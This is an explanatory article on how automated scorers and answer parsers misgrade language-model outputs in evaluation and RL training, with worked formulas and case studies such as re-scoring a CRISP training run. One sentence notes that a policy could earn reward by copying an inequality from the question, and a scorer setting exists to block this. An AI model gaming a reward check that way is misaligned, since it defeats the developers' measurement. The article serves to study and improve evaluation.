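# Reliability of automated scorers and parsers in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning evaluation

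## What does an automated scorer do?

An automated scorer is a program that returns a verdict on a language model's output, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Developers use automated scorers because one training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people could mark. Developers use the verdicts to calculate benchmark scores, which measure a model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems with known answers. In some forms of training, the verdicts also serve as the reward used to update the model. Papers on reinforcement learning often call the scorer a verifier, and some companies call it a grader.

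An automated scorer, also called a verifier, is a fairly simple program. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical scorer for mathematics, which extracts a piece of text from a model's response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a stored answer. Each step can go wrong. If the errors affect a model differently before and after training, its score can change even though it solves no more problems.

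### One answer from prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark problem asks for the probability that exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The benchmark stores 1/2 as the reference answer, which the scorer will compare with the model's answer. The evaluation program places the problem in a prompt and usually adds a formatting instruction, such as to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. Other evaluations show the format through solved examples. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the prompt for hard maths problems contained five solved examples, and a response had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

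The model then generates text. Suppose it points out that two of the four equally likely outcomes have exactly one head, and ends with the correct answer, `\boxed{0.5}`. Every evaluation limits the length of a response, so a response can also be cut off before it gives a final answer. Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, ran Alibaba's small Qwen3:4b model with its "thinking" mode off because, in preliminary runs, the long reasoning could use up much of the allowed length before the final-answer marker appeared.

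Next, in the extraction step, the scorer's parser picks out the text to treat as the final answer. Here it finds the box and returns 0.5. Parsers follow different rules. The one in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last boxed expression, since a model may revise its answer. Powers and colleagues search first for the marker that their prompt requests, then fall back on boxed expressions, numbers and concluding phrases. Fallback rules recover many answers that the first rule misses, but they sometimes pick up the wrong text. If the response had ended "0.5, or 1 chance in 2", a rule that takes the last number would return 2. A parser that looks only for the leaderboard's closing sentence would return nothing.

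Normalisation puts the extracted text in a standard form by removing spaces, stray punctuation, units and the like. It leaves the string 0.5 unchanged. If the model had written 50%, the result would depend on the program. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source scorer for mathematics, converts percentages to decimals, but a cruder rule that only deletes the percent sign would leave 50, which would not match 1/2.

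The scorer now has two short strings, 0.5 and 1/2, and the verdict depends on what it counts as equal:

- Exact string comparison finds different characters and returns 0.
- Numerical comparison converts both strings to numbers, checks that |0.5 − 1/2| is within some tolerance, and returns 1.
- Symbolic comparison passes both to a computer algebra program, which simplifies their difference to zero, and also returns 1.

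All three rules are in use. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* applies exact string matching to its maths datasets, so a decimal answer would fail if the stored answer were a fraction. In the reinforcement-learning library of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, the reward parser tests for symbolic equivalence if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise strips the spaces and compares strings. The same response can therefore earn 1 on one machine and 0 on another. The coin problem is invented, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) documents a similar real case, in which a rule-based scorer rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 even though it exactly equals the reference, 448/15625.

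Numerical comparison needs some tolerance, or 0.333333 would fail against 1/3, but a tolerance of 0.01 would also wrongly accept 0.495 as the answer to the coin problem.

Finally, the evaluation program averages the verdicts. If v<sub>i</sub> is the verdict on problem i and there are N problems, the score is (v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>N</sub>)/N. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the mistaken 0 for the coin problem lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points. The average does not show whether a 0 came from a model that cannot do probability, a response that ran out of space, or a correct decimal that was compared with a fraction.

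### Answer matching, unit tests and model judges

The coin example used answer matching, which works for problems with a short, definite answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, distinguishes scorers that match answers from scorers that run the response and scorers that are language models.

Automated scorers usually check code by running it. The scorer extracts the program from the model's output and applies unit tests, which call the program with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Notation matters much less here, since a Python function that returns `0.5` passes the same test as one that returns `1/2`. The weak point is the choice of tests, because they try only some inputs and a faulty program that handles those correctly will pass. Gupta and Joshi put scorers that run code in the same group as proof checkers, such as the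 one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

A model judge is a second language model that receives the response, grading instructions and usually the reference answer. *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation for a grading service the company is phasing out, includes a sample instruction to award 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. A judge can recognise "one half" as equal to 1/2 without a rule written for the case, which makes judges attractive for open-ended answers. But a judge can also accept a nonsensical response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reproduces a case in which the task was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100, and the reference answer was −50. The model miscopied the series and produced a string of empty boxes, and the judge accepted the response.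 The judge's verdict also has to be parsed, and OpenAI's version records 0 whenever the judge returns something other than a number.

### Training, and the two jobs of a scorer

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model on example outputs so that it learns to imitate them. The developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and adjusts the model to make similar responses more likely. The developer doesn't need a scorer for this training, but uses one afterwards to compare checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after the fine-tuning. The model picks up the form of the examples as well as knowledge, so a model trained on thousands of solutions that end in a boxed fraction will tend to end its own solutions the same way.

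Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires problems and a way of checking answers, but no example responses. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models. The model being trained (the policy) generates responses to a problem, the scorer assigns each one a reward, and the training procedure makes the rewarded responses more likely. In *Tulu 3*, a response earned 10 points if the scorer marked it correct and nothing otherwise. During RLVR, the policy learns which responses are correct only from the scorer. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with popularising the method, which now underlies most open reasoning models.

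A scorer can supply the reward during training and measure the result afterwards, and one program often does both. OpenAI designed its graders for both evaluation and fine-tuning. *Tulu 3* calculated rewards for MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the same answer-extraction logic it used in its MATH evaluation. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.0 per cent on that evaluation before the RLVR stage and 43.7 per cent after it.

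Using the same scorer for training and evaluation means that the model is rewarded for exactly what the developer hopes to improve, but every error in the reward also affects the evaluation. Suppose the scorer compares strings and the stored answers are fractions. Training rewards 1/2 and never 0.5, so the policy shifts towards fractions, and the final evaluation, which uses the same rule, records a gain on the coin problem. A scorer that treats the two as equal would have given the model full marks from the start.

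Some designers choose different scorer settings for rewards and for evaluation. For rewards, Hugging Face advises Math-Verify users to turn off the setting that repairs malformed LaTeX operators, so that the policy has to produce valid notation. Math-Verify also rejects an inequality by default when the reference answer is an interval, even if both describe the same numbers. Otherwise, a policy asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question.

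### Terms for scoring errors

| Term | Meaning | Example with reference 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | A correct answer that the scorer rejects | 0.5 receives 0 |
| False positive | A wrong answer that the scorer accepts | An empty box receives 1 |
| Coverage | The share of outputs on which the scorer returns a verdict at all | The algebra program times out on 3 of 100 answers, so coverage is 97% |
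| Strict scoring | Credit only for an answer in the requested format | "The probability is 0.5", without a box, receives 0 |
| Lenient scoring | Credit wherever the response clearly states the answer | The same sentence receives 1 |

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If 60 of 100 responses are correct, and the scorer rejects 6 of those and accepts 2 of the 40 wrong ones, the false-negative rate is 10 per cent and the false-positive rate is 5 per cent. The reported accuracy is then 56 per cent, while the true accuracy is 60 per cent. Published figures do not always follow this convention. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives 10.4 per cent for 52 false negatives among 500 items. That is a share of all items, so it understates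 the false-negative rate if any of the answers are wrong.

Coverage should be reported separately because a crash is easy to mistake for a judgement. Xin observes that a scorer that crashed on every wrong answer of some type would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero, as if it had correctly rejected them all. Many programs don't distinguish the two. OpenAI's grader for custom Python code, for instance, turns any exception into a grade of 0. Powers and colleagues instead sort each response into one of four classes: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure (text but no usable answer) and hard failure (a request to the model that times out, crashes or returns nothing). They count both kinds of failure as incorrect when they compute accuracy, but a reader can still see how many there were. The word "coverage" has another sense in research on models that may decline to answer, where *Aligning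 Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of predictions confident enough to keep.

A single program often offers both strict and lenient scoring. In the training library XTuner, the reward code for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has a "strict" setting that requires four hash signs before the number and a "flexible" setting that takes the last number in the response. The flexible setting only approximates lenient scoring as the table defines it, because the last number is not always the answer.

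### Wrong references and disobeyed formats

A score can also be too low because the answer key is wrong, even when the scorer works perfectly. If the benchmark had stored 1/4 as the answer to the coin problem, a flawless comparison would reject 0.5, and the remedy would be to correct the key. Such errors are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong. They add that deciding what counts as correct involves a choice. Most scorers check only the final answer, so a response earns full marks even if it argues that the chance must be 1/2 because exactly one head either appears or does not. If the goal is to measure valid reasoning, that result is a false positive.

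A model can solve a problem correctly and still not follow the prompt's instructions about format. Suppose the correct probability is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5. A scorer that rejects this answer is applying the stated rule if the prompt required a fraction, but the rejection is a false negative if the prompt didn't specify a form. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) reports that small models that did well under ordinary prompts often kept giving the usual correct answer when the prompt called for a different output, and that the smallest models did this most.

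Deducting marks for format is fair if the prompt states the requirement plainly and the format is part of what the score is meant to measure, as in a test of instruction following or a task whose output another program must read. It is hard to defend in a score that people will read as mathematical ability. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face found that models lost marks for correct answers because they didn't introduce the answer with the required wording.

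A missing box is weakest as evidence of a fault when it comes from a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow requests. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing such models for reasoning, argues that valid conclusions about a base model's reasoning require knowing whether it was trying to answer as instructed. A missing box is much stronger evidence of a fault in a model that has been trained to follow requests.

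The most informative practice is to report format failures separately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tests how reliably models carry out long sequences of steps, counts every response that lacks the requested answer tags or has no valid integer between them. The share was around 0.1 in most of its experiments. Qwen3-8B was an exception, but its format errors became negligible with thinking mode enabled, so a single accuracy figure would have wrongly counted formatting errors as failures to carry out the steps.

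## How can scoring errors look like improvement in the model?

A benchmark score depends on how many of the model's answers are correct and on how often the scorer misjudges them. Training can change both, and a short formula separates the two effects.

### The formula for measured accuracy

Let a be the model's true accuracy, t the share of its correct answers that the scorer accepts (one minus the false-negative rate), and f the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts (the false-positive rate). A crash or failed parse that the evaluation program records as 0 counts as a rejection.

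Correct answers make up a share a of all answers and contribute ta to the score. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute f(1 − a). The measured accuracy, m, is the sum:

m = ta + f(1 − a)

Grouping the terms that contain a gives:

m = f + (t − f)a = f + Ja

Here J = t − f is the Youden index, the number of points the score rises when true accuracy rises by one point. A perfect scorer has t = 1 and f = 0, so J = 1 and the score equals the true accuracy. A scorer that accepts 30 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0, and its score is 30 per cent however good the model is.

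Solving the formula for a gives an estimate of true accuracy once t and f have been estimated on answers with known labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978), and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

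An imperfect scorer can report the right score by chance, because its errors can cancel out. Suppose the true accuracy is 60 per cent, and the scorer accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones. The reported score is 54 + 6 = 60 per cent, which is right. But if true accuracy rises to 70 per cent, the same scorer reports 67.5 per cent, so a gain of 10 points appears as 7.5. A scorer that gives the right total for one checkpoint may therefore still measure gains incorrectly.

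### Splitting a measured gain

Now write 0 for the checkpoint before training and 1 for the checkpoint after it. The measured gain is m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>. To split it, add and subtract the score that the new checkpoint would get if the scorer's error rates had stayed as they were, t<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>0</sub>(1 − a<sub>1</sub>). The result is exact:

m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub> = J<sub>0</sub>(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>) + (t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>0</sub>)a<sub>1</sub> + (f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>0</sub>)(1 − a<sub>1</sub>)

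- **J<sub>0</sub>(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>)** is the real improvement, multiplied by the scorer's J before training. If the error rates don't change, this is the whole of the measured gain. With t at 70 per cent and f at 1 per cent, a real rise from 60 to 70 per cent moves the score from 42.4 to 49.3, a gain of 6.9 points instead of 10.
- **(t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>0</sub>)a<sub>1</sub>** is the effect of a change in the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts. It is positive if the trained model writes its correct answers in a form that the scorer handles better.
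- **(f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>0</sub>)(1 − a<sub>1</sub>)** is the effect of a change in the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepts. It is positive if, for example, more of the trained model's faulty programs pass a weak set of unit tests.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems both before and after fine-tuning, and the scorer accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers both times. Before fine-tuning, the model often leaves out the box that the scorer looks for, so the scorer accepts only 70 per cent of its correct answers. Afterwards the model nearly always writes the box, and the scorer accepts 98 per cent. The score rises from 42.4 per cent to 59.2 per cent, although the model solves no more problems than before. The whole gain of 16.8 points, (0.98 − 0.70) × 0.60, comes from the scorer accepting more of the correct answers. A larger benchmark would narrow the confidence interval around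 this gain but would not remove it.

A change in the scorer's error rates can also hide a real improvement. If true accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent while t, the share of correct answers marked correct, falls from 98 to 84 per cent, the score drops slightly, from 59.2 to 59.1 per cent.

A change in the false positive rate, f, shifts the score more when more of the model's answers are wrong, so false positives matter most on hard benchmarks. If f rises from 1 to 10 per cent, it adds 3.6 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, but 7.2 points at a true accuracy of 20 per cent. A change in the true positive rate, t, has a larger effect when more answers are correct.

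If true accuracy had stayed at about 42 per cent, a rise of four percentage points in t would have been enough to produce the 1.7-point gain that *Tulu 3* reported on MATH. This calculation is not evidence that t rose.

When accuracy and error rates change together, the gain can be divided in more than one way. If a rises from 60 to 70 per cent and t from 70 to 98 per cent, the score rises by 26.5 points. The formula above assigns 6.9 of those points to the model and 19.6 to the scorer. An equally exact version, which uses J after training and accuracy before it, assigns 9.7 to the model and 16.8 to the scorer. Anyone who reports the scorer's share of a gain should therefore state which version they used.

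### Why the error rates change between models

*Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods that train models on their own outputs, argues that a consistently strict grader lowers measured accuracy at every checkpoint, and that this effect largely cancels out in the difference between checkpoints. The formula supports this if J is close to 1 and stays the same. But the same strict rule can reject many of one checkpoint's correct answers and few of another's. *Phantom Gains* allows for this by recording which extraction rule found each answer, since a model that stopped writing boxes would otherwise appear to have lost ability. It also argues that responses that hit the length limit don't distort the comparison if their share is stable across checkpoints, but distort it severely if that share changes.

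J therefore depends on the answers being marked as well as on the scorer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two model judges that each marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. On maths questions the gaps were smaller, and the confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

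Even so, Mistral Large's raw verdicts on the maths questions put the two models 4.6 points apart, when their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points in the opposite direction. Fiedler compared two separate models, whose answers may differ more than those of two checkpoints of one model. But training can change a model's style a great deal, and a re-scoring experiment from May 2026 shows how much that can matter.

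### Three scores for the same answers

In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post on his personal blog, Zhengze Zhou reports that two scorers gave results that differed by about 20 percentage points on the same responses from Qwen3 models. Zhou noticed the gap while working on CRISP, a training method that shortens a model's reasoning. To find the cause, Zhou kept the responses fixed and changed only the scorer.

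Qwen3 answered each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 eight times, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. The prompt asked the model to finish with a line giving its answer after "Answer:", but Alibaba had trained it to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`. The model often wrote only the box, and sometimes wrote both.

Zhou compared three scorers:

- **The answer-line scorer** searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:" and takes what follows. It tidies the notation with a fixed list of rules, then compares strings. This is the unmodified scorer that comes with DAPO-Math, a set of training problems.
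- **The answer-or-box scorer** does the same, but looks for a boxed expression if it finds no answer line.
- **Math-Verify** uses its own extraction rules and tests for symbolic equality.

For Qwen3-8B before CRISP training, the answer-line scorer gave 18.55 per cent, the answer-or-box scorer 78.15 per cent and Math-Verify 96.35 per cent. All three scored the same 4,000 responses, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences.

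The 59.6-point gap between the answer-line and answer-or-box scorers comes from extraction, since both use the same string comparison but the second also finds answers in boxes. Most of the remaining 18.2 points probably come from comparison. Zhou's examples include the mismatch between 0.5 and 1/2 seen in the coin problem, a model answer of 2√2 where the reference was √8, and a model answer of x² − 2x + 1 where the reference was (x − 1)².

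Results on AIME, a harder competition whose answers are always whole numbers, support this explanation. Whole numbers leave little room for differences in notation, and Math-Verify's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams were only 1.3 to 3.3 points higher than the answer-or-box scorer's.

Zhou attributes the whole 18.2 points to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, so the experiment does not isolate the comparison step. The true accuracy also may not be 96.35 per cent. If a problem asked for a factorised expression, symbolic comparison could accept x² − 2x + 1 because it equals (x − 1)², even though it would be a poor answer. The post reports no manual check of the verdicts.

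*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests extraction alone more cleanly by applying three extraction rules to the same Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The score was 90.37 per cent with a rule that took the last number, 87.87 per cent with a strict rule that required four hash signs, and 54.59 per cent with a loose rule that searched for typical phrases and equals signs. A scorer that accepts more formats therefore does not always accept more correct answers.

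A low score under an unfamiliar format can have causes other than scoring errors. *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post by Sang, Xu and colleagues from the same group, tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 9.5 per cent of responses had a correct answer in a box that the answer-line rule missed. Crediting those responses raised accuracy across three benchmarks from 55.2 to 64.8 per cent, still well below the accuracy under a prompt that asked for a box. Sang and colleagues suspect that the "Answer:" instruction itself made the model reason worse. In the formula, changing the prompt can lower a as well as t. Their comparison also used a stricter matching rule for the "Answer:" prompt, which may account for part of the remaining gap. Zhou's later experiment avoids this ambiguity because it applied every scorer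 to the same text.

### One training run, three results

CRISP trains a model to imitate itself. One copy, the teacher, receives an instruction to be concise. The other, the student, receives the ordinary prompt and learns to produce text to which the teacher assigns high probability. The method uses no reference answers, so the reward cannot favour a particular answer format, but the training still changed the format. After 100 training steps, a typical Qwen3-8B response to a MATH-500 problem had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

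Zhou scored the responses from before and after training with the same three scorers:

| Model | Scorer | Before CRISP (%) | After 100 steps (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer-line | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer-or-box | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer-line | 35.05 | 84.17 | +49.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer-or-box | 71.73 | 84.55 | +12.8 |
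| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 94.53 | 91.00 | −3.5 |

Depending on the scorer, the same training run made Qwen3-8B enormously better, moderately better or slightly worse at mathematics.

The two models changed their style in two ways. First, they began to use the answer line that the prompt had asked for. After training, the answer-line scorer came within 0.8 points of the answer-or-box scorer on both models. Second, their notation became plainer. Zhou observes that Qwen3 drops LaTeX decoration before it drops content when asked to be concise, and the student learned this from the teacher. A fraction that the original model wrote with large brackets and display-style commands became 1/2, which the string comparison could match.

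The table suggests that the answer line contributed far more to the jump in the answer-line score than the plainer notation did, although Zhou mainly credits the notation. Plainer notation would also have helped the answer-or-box scorer, which uses the same string comparison, but its score for Qwen3-8B rose by only 7.6 points. The other 58.9 points of the rise in the answer-line score therefore come from answers that the answer-line scorer had previously failed to find.

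The moderate gain in the table resembles one the developers had already published. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (2026), the first version of the CRISP paper, reported that MATH-500 accuracy rose from 77.7 to 86.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 70.0 to 86.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B. These figures are close to the answer-or-box scores. The developers explained the gains by arguing that every unnecessary token is another chance to make a mistake, and they modelled mathematically how such mistakes accumulate.

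Math-Verify gave the original Qwen3-14B a score of 94.53 per cent, which leaves room for a gain of at most 5.5 points. Unless Math-Verify accepted many wrong answers, most of the published 16.1-point gain cannot have come from the model getting better at mathematics.

A later version of the paper makes the weaker claim that CRISP preserves accuracy, and improves it when the original model has room to improve. This version reports 95.7 per cent on MATH-500 for the trained Qwen3-8B, near its original accuracy. However, the two versions differ in more than the scorer. The later training run shortened responses by 31.6 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent in the earlier one.

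### A fourth scorer and the apparent loss

Zhou traced most of the 3.4-point fall in Qwen3-8B's Math-Verify score to another extraction problem, rather than to shorter reasoning making the model slightly worse. Many of the trained model's responses ended with an answer line and no box, as the prompt had requested. Outside LaTeX, Math-Verify's default rules recognise only numbers and arithmetic expressions that begin with a digit, so they missed answers such as "Evelyn", "north" or the letter of a multiple-choice option, along with some fractions and sets in plain text.

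Zhou's fourth scorer runs Math-Verify twice, first on the response as usual and then on the text after "Answer:", which it puts in a box. It accepts the response if either pass succeeds. After training, this scorer accepted another 129 of the 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B and another 219 from Qwen3-14B, which raised their scores to about 96.2 and 96.5 per cent. Before training, it added at most 0.73 points.

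Under the two-pass scorer, Qwen3-8B's score fell by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. Qwen3-14B's score rose by between 1.2 and 1.9 points, whereas under Math-Verify it fell by 3.5 points.

We can roughly estimate how the error rates changed if we assume that the two-pass scorer's verdicts on Qwen3-8B are all correct and that the other scorers accept no wrong answers. Under these assumptions, the share of correct answers that the answer-line scorer accepted, t, rose from about 19 per cent before training to 88 per cent afterwards. For the answer-or-box scorer, t rose from about 81 to 89 per cent, and for Math-Verify it fell from at least 99 to about 97 per cent. Almost all of the answer-line scorer's 66.4-point gain therefore comes from the term (t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>0</sub>)a<sub>1</sub>.

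The assumption is unproven. The two-pass scorer accepts every answer that Math-Verify accepts and can accept others, including wrong ones. For example, if a response has one answer in its box and a different one on its answer line, the scorer gives credit if either is correct. The evidence comes from a blog post by a developer of the method and covers only one training method and one family of models. However, the post casts doubt on a gain that the developers themselves had published, so it is hard to dismiss as promotion. The comparison between scorers is also simple enough for others to repeat.

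### Why using one scorer is not enough

Zhou recommends applying one scorer to both checkpoints. This is necessary because mixing scorers can make the same training run look like a large gain or a loss. For Qwen3-8B, using the answer-line scorer before training and Math-Verify after it would show a gain of 74.5 points, while the reverse would show a loss of 11.4 points.

But each row of the table above uses a single scorer for both checkpoints, and the measured change for Qwen3-8B still ranges from +66.4 to −3.4 points. Using one scorer keeps the rules the same, but t and f can still differ between checkpoints, and a measured gain is free of scoring effects only if these error rates stay constant.

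*EvE* (2026), a paper on an alternative to the Adam optimizer, found the same problem after supervised fine-tuning. Its strict scorer required four hash signs before the answer. This favoured the fine-tuned checkpoints over the original model, because they had learned that format in fine-tuning. Under a flexible scorer, the original model beat every fine-tuned checkpoint by at least 14 points. *EvE* had chosen the training settings by how well the model predicted held-out text, and a model can improve at that by learning the answer format without getting better at arithmetic.

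## How do parsers extract the wrong answer, or none?

A parser applies a fixed rule to text that can take almost any form. If a response doesn't fit the rule, the parser may return nothing or return text that isn't the model's answer. Empty results are easy to count if the scorer records them, but a wrong extraction looks like any other answer, so the scorer compares it with the reference and usually rejects it. In Zhou's experiment, most of the apparent gain under the answer-line scorer came from empty results, because the original model often put its answer only in a box.

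### Five extraction rules and how they fail

Suppose a problem says that a baker makes 48 rolls, sells 30 and gives away 6, and asks how many are left. The correct answer is 12. The responses below are invented.

One common rule looks for a phrase that the prompt requested, such as "Answer:", and returns the rest of the line. If the response ends "That leaves 12 rolls", the parser finds no match and returns nothing. If it ends "Answer: 12, since 48 − 30 − 6 = 12", the parser returns the whole explanation, which doesn't match the reference answer. The phrase can also appear in the reasoning. A model might write "Answer: 18", then subtract the 6 rolls the baker gave away and write "Answer: 12". A parser that takes the first match returns 18.

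A boxed expression has a clear beginning and end, so text after the answer does no harm, but the parser has to find the right closing brace. Many parsers use a regular expression (regex), a pattern describing the text to match. A simple pattern that reads from `\boxed{` to the next closing brace works for `\boxed{12}`, but it returns `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` because the fraction also contains braces. Responses with several boxes cause a different error. If a problem asks for both solutions of x² = 9 and the model writes `\boxed{3}` and `\boxed{-3}`, a parser that takes the last box returns only −3.

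A parser that takes the last number in the response works even if the model ignores the requested format, but it fails when the model mentions another number after the answer. From "There are 12 rolls left, 36 fewer than the baker made", it returns 36 instead of 12.

For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent rule takes the last option letter mentioned, so the parser returns D from "(B) is correct. Option (D) forgets the rolls given away". A looser version takes the last capital letter that stands alone, and it returns I from "The answer is (B), as far as I can tell".

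Some parsers, including the one in Zhou's answer-line scorer, search only a fixed window at the end of the response to skip the reasoning. If the window is 300 characters long and the model writes "Answer: 12" followed by 400 characters checking its work, the parser returns nothing. A longer window would include the answer, but also more of the reasoning, with its false starts.

The token limit can cut off a response before it reaches an answer, for example at "48 − 30 = 18, and now I subtract the 6". A parser that needs an answer phrase or a box reasonably returns nothing, but one that takes the last number returns 6, and the scorer records the truncated response as an ordinary wrong answer.

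### What a fallback rule gains and loses

When a parser falls back on a looser rule, it recovers some correct answers, which lowers the false-negative rate. But it also extracts text from incorrect responses, and some of that text matches the reference by chance, which raises the false-positive rate.

Suppose 60 of 100 responses are correct. The strict rule finds no answer in 18 of the correct responses and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, and the scorer judges the rest correctly, so the score is 42 per cent. A fallback that takes the last number then recovers 15 of the 18 correct responses. It also returns the reference answer for 3 of the 20 wrong ones, perhaps because the model ended by explaining why that answer could not be right. The new score is 42 + 15 + 3 = 60 per cent, which matches the true accuracy even though six verdicts are still wrong. The false-negative rate has fallen from 30 to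 5 per cent, and the false-positive rate has risen from 0 to 7.5 per cent.

Lucky matches are more common on multiple-choice tests, since a random letter is right a quarter of the time when there are four options. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Depending on the model, 2.8 to 6.8 per cent of responses stopped before the reasoning was finished, mainly because the model had started repeating itself.

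Jo and colleagues then scored each model's unfinished responses with the rule that had given that model its highest overall score. For Qwen3-14B, that rule searched for phrases such as "X is the answer" and found no valid answer in 43.6 per cent of the unfinished responses. For R1-Llama-8B, a DeepSeek reasoning model, the rule looked for an option letter near the end and found no letter in only 7.8 per cent. However, just 26.6 per cent of R1-Llama-8B's unfinished responses were marked correct, about the rate expected from random letters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the models also differ, but it does suggest that many of the extra letters were not answers the model had worked out.

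### Parsing failures in 36 models

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a parser fails when it looks for a phrase the model was told to use. The study gave 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, questions from 15 benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions, maths problems and questions about a supplied passage. The prompt told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and responses could run to 2,048 tokens.

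To establish which responses were correct, the researchers used a larger model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to judge each one against the reference. Eleven people also labelled a sample, giving 3,212 labels in all, and agreed with the judge 97.5 per cent of the time. The share of responses in which the parser found no answer varied widely:

| Model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
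|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 6.3 | 54.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |

A model's parsing failure rate on one test is a poor predictor of its rate on another. EuroLLM 1.7B rarely produced an answer the parser could extract on MMLU but usually did on GSM8K, while Llama-3 70B showed the opposite pattern. Larger models usually failed less often, but Llama-3 70B failed five times as often on MATH as Llama-3 8B. The high failure rates on AIME may be partly due to the token limit, since AIME problems need long solutions.

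A failed parse lowers the score only if the response was correct. On AIME 2024, the parser extracted no answer from any response by Llama-3 1B or Llama-3 70B. This lowered the smaller model's score by 3.3 percentage points, or one problem out of 30, and the larger model's by 33.3 points. On MATH, Llama-3 70B scored 73.1 points lower under the parser than under the judge, and failed parses accounted for 71.5 of those points. Across the five maths benchmarks, it dropped by an average of 30.4 points and 13.3 places in the ranking of 36 models. The judge disagrees with people far too rarely to explain a gap of that size.

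Qwen-3 32B fell even further on the multiple-choice tests, by an average of 17.6 places, although the parser nearly always found its answer line. Failed parses accounted for only 0.5 points of its loss, while it lost 23.3 points on answers counted as successfully parsed. The published pattern captures everything on the line after "Final answer:". From "Final answer: C) 12 rolls", it would capture "C) 12 rolls", which an exact comparison with C would reject. The extra text may therefore explain Qwen's loss. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues blame wordy answers for similar losses on the questions about a passage. If extra text is also the cause here, a developer who checked only the parse-failure rate would have missed nearly the whole problem.

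Parsing errors on other models' answers can also raise a model's rank. Gemma-3 4B ranked an average of 6.2 places higher on the multiple-choice tests under the parser than under the judge, although its own score was only 0.3 points higher.

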